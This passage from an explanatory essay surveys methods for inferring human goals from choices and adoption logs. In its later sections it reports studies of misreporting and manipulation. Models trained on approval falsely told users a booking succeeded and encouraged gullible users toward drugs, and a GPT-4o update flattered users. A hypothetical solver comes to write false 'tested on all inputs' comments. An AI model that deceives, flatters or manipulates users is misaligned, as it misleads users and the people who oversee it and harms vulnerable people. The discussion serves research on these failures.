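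When Findeis and colleagues planted principles, such as always preferring cats to dogs, the method often recovered something close to them. The result is harder to judge for real choices. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs each rated by four people, GPT-4o predicted the majority's choices about as well without a constitution as with one. Its success with the constitution therefore didn't show that the constitution contained people's reasons, because the model already agreed with most of the choices.

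A more informative test reversed all the choices, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of these reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, though it had extracted the principles from only 65 pairs. The constitutions evidently contained information from the data. But Findeis and colleagues caution that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that the constitutions cannot show that people actually used the principles. For example, a principle favouring overly long answers correctly predicted 57% of the choices it applied to in Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). Hardly anyone wants an answer to be too long, but long answers may tend to contain more of what people do want, and length is hard to separate from those qualities if they usually occur together.

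Later work confirms that constitutions with substantially different content can fit about equally well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the method on three data sets with six combinations of language models. On average, the method correctly predicted 64.5% of new choices.

Even a fixed constitution doesn't determine what to choose when its principles conflict, such as when one favours brevity and another favours detail, because it gives them no weights. Clifford and colleagues compared a language model that reads the whole list with a majority vote among the principles, and the two methods agreed on only 73% of choices. Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about which answer it favoured roughly 73% of the time, compared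 with about 81% when one model judged the same pair twice. Rewriting the principles for clarity raised the agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78%, but improved the predictions by only one percentage point.

Movva and colleagues take the weights from the data instead. They train a network to describe the differences between answers using 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair, then estimate how each feature affects people's choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.672 on average across seven data sets, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that can't be interpreted. They also had people's written explanations for 5,000 choices. In 60% of cases, at least one of the active features matched the explanation, compared with 33% for features that weren't active. This match is better evidence about people's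 reasons than predictive accuracy alone, though people also misreport why they chose something.

These scores alone don't show how much of people's preferences a method has missed, because they also depend on how noisy the choices are. In one data set in *VISTA* (2026), simulated people choose food according to how much they like spicy and vegetarian dishes. Even using their exact tastes, a method could predict only 66% of their choices. An accuracy of 65% could therefore mean that a method has recovered almost all of their preferences, while the same score on less noisy choices could mean it has recovered very little.

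### Which papers scientists build on

Citations are also a kind of adoption record, since they show which published results other researchers used or at least thought worth mentioning. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model called Scientific Judge to compare two papers and pick the one the scientific community received better, as measured by signals such as citations. It did better than strong language models that lacked this training. Its learning also carried over to papers from later years, other measures of a paper's reception and fields outside its training data.

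The model succeeded in new fields, so it probably did not just memorise which topics were fashionable. But several explanations remain. Researchers may cite a paper because it is true and important, because it provides a tool they need, or because reviewers expect to see it. Clear writing and broad claims could also attract citations in any field. These features probably often occur together in successful papers, so the model could predict citations well without weighting each one correctly.

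Inferring people's goals from their preferences is also especially hard in science. One researcher may cite a theorem to help cure a disease, another to understand the mathematics and a third to get a paper published, but each citation adds one to the same count. The count therefore contains little information about what scientists would want if, for example, a result were useful for medicine but also made it easier to build a weapon.

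### Inferring values from other values

The *value generalization problem*, as de Font-Reaulx calls it, is to predict how a person values outcomes that her behaviour has never involved. For example, he would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never done anything that shows this. The problem becomes more serious as an AI system can influence more outcomes. A system that only picks the next song needs to predict only a person's taste in music, while a more powerful one may need to predict her attitude to disasters that have never happened.

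Statistics about other people can help infer some of the goals that a person's recorded choices don't show. Spotify predicts whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band, and VISTA infers people's values from a few survey answers, using data that include 5,652 respondents from the United States and Britain. But de Font-Reaulx thinks such methods can't solve the whole problem, because many values depend on a person's particular situation and some outcomes have no precedent.

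His solution relies on the connections between values. People want many things because they expect them to help with something more basic. Suppose Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help. We can infer that she values being vaccinated, even if she has never considered it. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ),

where r(o) is how much she values o for its own sake and x₁ to xₙ are other outcomes that o affects. In its simple version, his definition of impact reduces to

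Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)].

The first bracket is how much better x is for her than its absence, and the second is how much she thinks o raises the chance of x. If staying healthy is worth 100 more to Miriam than having the flu, and she thinks a vaccine would raise her chance of staying healthy from 80% to 92%, then being vaccinated is worth 100 × 0.12 = 12 to her.

According to de Font-Reaulx, researchers have neglected the connections between a person's values because they usually represent values with a utility function. A utility function can represent that Miriam values both the vaccine and her health, but not that she values the vaccine because of her health. An algorithm that observes her getting vaccinated might infer that she enjoys it, and never infer that she wants to be healthy. He also argues that these connections make values much more predictable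 than their variety suggests. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

This example shows that we can predict some values without having observed them. But it is weak evidence that behaviour reveals them, since de Font-Reaulx has no information about the cousin's behaviour. He instead assumes that nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and injury. A solver would learn that assumption from human text before Ana had adopted anything, but would not learn it from sorting routines alone, even after a million adoptions.

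The formula lets us calculate what a vaccine is worth to Miriam from her basic values and beliefs. Working backward from an adoption record is harder, because we again have to separate what someone wants from what they believe. If speed is worth 10 to Ana, she may enjoy fast code for its own sake, or she may think it raises her chance of keeping a customer worth 50 to her by 20 percentage points. De Font-Reaulx's framework can represent both explanations, which a single utility number can't, but Ana's choices between routines don't show which is right.

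Some values have no connection to the domain. He lists the preservation of the tiger among the things people care about, and it is hard to see how any choice between sorting routines could depend on that. Knowing that values form a rational structure doesn't help if no chain of reasons connects the routines Ana adopts to her feelings about tigers. The structure shows how derived values follow from basic ones, but not how many basic values she has or what they are.

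Finally, de Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value depends on a false belief. A person may value smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. Likewise, Ana may want fast code only because she wrongly believes her customers notice the delay. An analyst who worked all this out would still have to decide whether her goal is the speed she wants now or the readable code she would want if she knew the truth.

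## Predicting and influencing choices without knowing goals

A system could predict every choice Ana will ever make without knowing whether she wants speed, readable code or a quiet code review, because prediction requires only her policy. In the impossibility theorem about unknown planners, the analyst knows her complete policy and still can't determine her goal.

The same knowledge is enough to influence her. For example, she might take Clear on calm days but, under a deadline, whichever version is listed first. A solver with this information can get her to adopt almost any routine by waiting for a deadline and listing that routine first. This works whether she is panicking, wants exactly what she takes, or hates it and chooses it by mistake, because all three explanations produce the same policy.

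### Which uses are safe

A real log contains only part of Ana's policy, so some uses of the log go beyond the data and may depend on her goal. Skalse and colleagues say a use has *ambiguity tolerance* if every goal that fits the data leads to the same answer.

Predicting choices from similar menus passes this test. If the log shows that Ana takes Clear over Fast on half of all days, every goal that fits the log predicts a 50% chance that she will do so tomorrow.

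The solver can't use the old log alone to decide how to act for her in a changed environment. Suppose it picks a version for her once the nightly tidying program is running. It should pick Fast if she only put up with Clear to keep the project tidy, but Clear if she enjoys Clear and dislikes tidiness. Both goals fit the old log equally well.

Choosing for her in unchanged circumstances is safe only if we know how she errs, because otherwise either version could be the best one for her. If she is noisily rational, the goals that fit her choices differ by potential shaping and similar changes, which don't affect which policy is best for her. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they studied are enough to identify the best policy. An exception is error-free comparisons of histories, which only rank the histories, and a ranking isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain.

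| Use of the old log | Ana is noisily rational | Her planner is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting choices from similar menus | Safe | Safe |
| Choosing for her in unchanged circumstances | Safe | Unsafe |
| Choosing for her once the project is tidied every night | Unsafe | Unsafe |

"Safe" means only that a use passes this test. The deadline trick passes it too.

### Predicting the effects of a change

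Econometricians call a prediction about changed circumstances a *counterfactual*. A counterfactual is identified if every model that fits the data gives the same answer. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which counterfactuals are identified when the rewards are not.

The table applies two changes to the goals that all led Ana to take Clear half the time when her discount factor was 0.5.

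| Change | Indifferent | Wants tidiness | Enjoys Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a bonus worth 1 whenever she adopts Clear | 73% Clear | 73% Clear | 73% Clear |
| Her direct liking or dislike for Clear over Fast halves | 50% Clear | 62% Clear | 38% Clear |

We can predict the effect of the bonus because her choices determine how her total reward from always adopting Clear compares with her total from always adopting Fast. Suppose she wants tidiness and starts with a messy project. Always adopting Clear gives her −1.69 on the first day and 0.31 on every later day. Each day counts half as much as the one before, so the later days add up to 0.31 and the total is −1.38. Always adopting Fast gives −0.69 a day, which also adds up to −1.38. The two totals are also equal under the other goals. A bonus of known size changes the comparison by a known amount, so we don't need to know the rewards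 themselves.

The effect of removing an option from the menu is also identified, provided that the remaining options still lead where they did before. The effect of changing some rewards by a percentage generally isn't, because the size of the change depends on the unknown rewards. Changes in where actions lead, such as the nightly tidying, generally don't have identified effects either. The effect of adding an option is identified only if its rewards and consequences are suitable combinations of those of existing options.

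Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with American farmland, whose owners decide each year whether to plant crops. One model assumed certain costs of switching between land uses were zero, while another estimated them from land prices. The long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns is identified, and both models predicted the same response. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax.

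Even the effect of a known bonus can become unpredictable when people react to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, reports that such effects are not identified in games. If Ana's reviewers change their standards in response to what she adopts, her response to a bonus also depends on how they react, and the simple calculation no longer predicts it.

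Predicting how well off Ana will be is also harder than predicting what she will do. Suppose her project becomes twice as important to her, which doubles all her rewards. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' results imply that we can predict her new choices but not whether she gains. She gains if her rewards are mostly positive and loses if they are mostly negative, but her choices don't reveal the zero point. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues later calculated bounds on average welfare and other outcomes that the data don't determine exactly, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

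Removing options and paying bonuses are two simple ways to steer people's choices. An operator who wants more programmers to adopt Clear could predict the effect of removing another version from the menu without knowing why anyone likes Clear. To predict the effect of a bonus, the operator would also have to know how much the programmers value the bonus relative to their other rewards.

### Choosing cautiously among candidate goals

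Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the test of ambiguity tolerance gives only a yes or no. A use fails even if the remaining goals call for almost the same action, in which case the consequences may be minor. The test can also be difficult to apply to complicated uses.

They instead assign a loss L(r, x) to each action x, which measures how bad x would be if r were the true reward function. They then choose the action that minimises

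the largest value of L(r, x) over all reward functions r that fit the data.

The loss that remains in the worst case measures how uninformative the data are for that use.

In one example, a simulated person named Alice travels along a three-lane road and values some of the objects on it more than others. An algorithm uses six pieces of feedback from her to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true figure is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit the feedback give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm picks the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick one reward function that fits and treat it as the truth, which could produce an error of up to 1.64.

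Halving the worst error is useful, but the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which way Alice prefers to steer. The figure of 0.82 may be the more valuable result, because it shows that the analyst needs more feedback before relying on the estimate.

The safest estimate may not fit the data. If the data rule out every value for some reward except −1 and 1, the cautious choice is still 0. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this conflicts with the usual practice of looking for a reward function that fits.

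Their method works best when the data have already excluded most goals. If nothing is known about Ana's planner, the candidates include every reward function and its exact opposite, and a cautious choice can guarantee only that she loses at most half of the maximum possible loss. The method also weights implausible goals as heavily as plausible ones, because Lazzati and Metelli assume that the analyst has no probabilities for the candidates.

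### Mistaking prediction for understanding

Developers often assume that a system that predicts behaviour well has learned what people want, so they don't ask whether its use depends on knowing people's goals. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this mistake is common and easy to miss. In their example, a smart pantry that replaces small bags of Doritos with large ones is meant to learn its owner's preferences but learns only what he will eat. It would be a success if its purpose were to make him eat more. A developer who judged the pantry by its predictions would see nothing wrong, because the owner does eat what it orders.

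Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook's news feed. The algorithm that orders posts ranked those by friends of another race lower than those by friends of the same race, even after allowing for users' interest in the content. In surveys, users valued both kinds of post equally. People choose new friends more deliberately than they choose posts, and the algorithm that suggests new friends showed no such pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure increased the bias. They conclude that the news feed algorithm had learned from quick, automatic reactions that users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

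Kleinberg and colleagues argue that trying to work out a person's mental state from behaviour can still help, even though nobody can do it perfectly. Search engines improved when their developers allowed for people's habit of clicking on the top results, even though they were still far from knowing everything a searcher had in mind. Likewise, a better pantry would keep ordering fruit and vegetables but stay "open to multiple possible motivations here with the Doritos". It would then have something like a range of possible goals for the person, and it could act cautiously where the range is wide.

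To narrow the range, they suggest comparing automatic acts, such as clicking on an article, with more deliberate ones, such as reading it to the end. Developers could also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar people. For a solver, developers might compare the keystroke Ana uses to accept a routine with whether she still uses that routine a month later. These methods assume that deliberate choices are closer than automatic ones to what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of preferences and concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

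### Influence learned from approval

The pantry is at least meant to learn what its owner likes. A system can also learn to influence people when its training rewards only their approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models to produce answers that earn a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down, using other language models to simulate the users.

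In one task, a user asks the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

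In another task, users discussed temptations such as drug use with a chatbot therapist. Only 2% of the users were gullible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, and gave the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because so few conversations triggered the behaviour.

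No step of this training estimated what users wanted. The model only had to learn which answers earned approval from which people. However, it started with a great deal of knowledge about people from its earlier training, and the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their other tasks was unrealistic, because users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience. The experiments show that training on user approval can make a model manipulative, but they don't show how often this happens with real users.

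A case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. For this update, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

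Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it based on their reactions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The case shows that users' approval can be a poor test for flattery, since people may like being flattered. Because several changes happened at once, it is unclear from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

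Recent research suggests that approval is only one source of the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and go along with their beliefs. Most of it was present before the models had learned from any comparisons between answers, and apparently came from ordinary text and example conversations. Training on comparisons increased sycophancy in only four of nine tests, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

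In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted how often the answer people preferred agreed more with the user than the rejected one did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. Some of this agreement was appropriate, because the user was right. When users made unsound moral claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Whether people reward flattery therefore depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to judge.

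Adding a matching profile of the user just before the question had a clearer effect, increasing inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This did not require the models to learn anything new or infer the user's ultimate goals.

These findings don't contradict those of Williams and colleagues. Most of the comparisons came from ordinary conversations, whereas Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained their models on users' reactions to the models' own latest answers, in situations where manipulation led to better reactions. A solver whose developers keep retraining it on adoptions is more like the second case.

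### Solvers meant to know little about people

A solver can influence Ana without identifying her goals, by learning what she adopts. Developers who want to limit what a solver learns about people therefore can't rely on unidentifiable goals alone to make adoption logs harmless. Unidentifiable goals do reduce some dangers. A solver that can't determine what Ana wants can't reliably work out what she would want in a new situation, and its influence may fail when her circumstances change.

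This can happen even to a solver that has only seen sorting routines. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of its routines happens to contain the false comment "tested on all inputs". Programmers adopt 60% of routines with the comment and 40% of otherwise identical routines without it. In each round of training, the developers make the solver produce each kind in proportion to how many of that kind programmers adopted in the previous round. The ratio of routines with the comment to routines without it then grows by a factor of 60/40 = 1.5 per round. After 20 rounds, about 77% of routines contain the comment. The solver needs no concept of trust or deception and no information about anyone's goals.

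The developers also can't tell from adoptions alone whether the solver is serving Ana or misleading her. Programmers may adopt more routines with the comment because it misleads them, or because they like well-documented code and don't care whether the comment is true. Both explanations fit the same adoption rates. The same ambiguity keeps the solver from learning Ana's goals.

A more direct protection is to keep people's approval out of the training signal. Developers could reward the solver for sorting routines that pass tests and run quickly, and for proofs that pass a computer check. They could also withhold user profiles from the solver so that it can't adapt its outputs to the people most easily swayed. Approval is harder to leave out of training when only human judgement can assess a design.

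Keeping the log away from the solver isn't enough if the developers use the log to choose which solver to release. Suppose they train ten solvers on running times alone and release the one whose routines programmers adopt most often. A solver that happens to write reassuring comments has an advantage, even though none of the ten was trained on adoption records. OpenAI made a similar choice when it released the flattering update because the users who tried it liked it.
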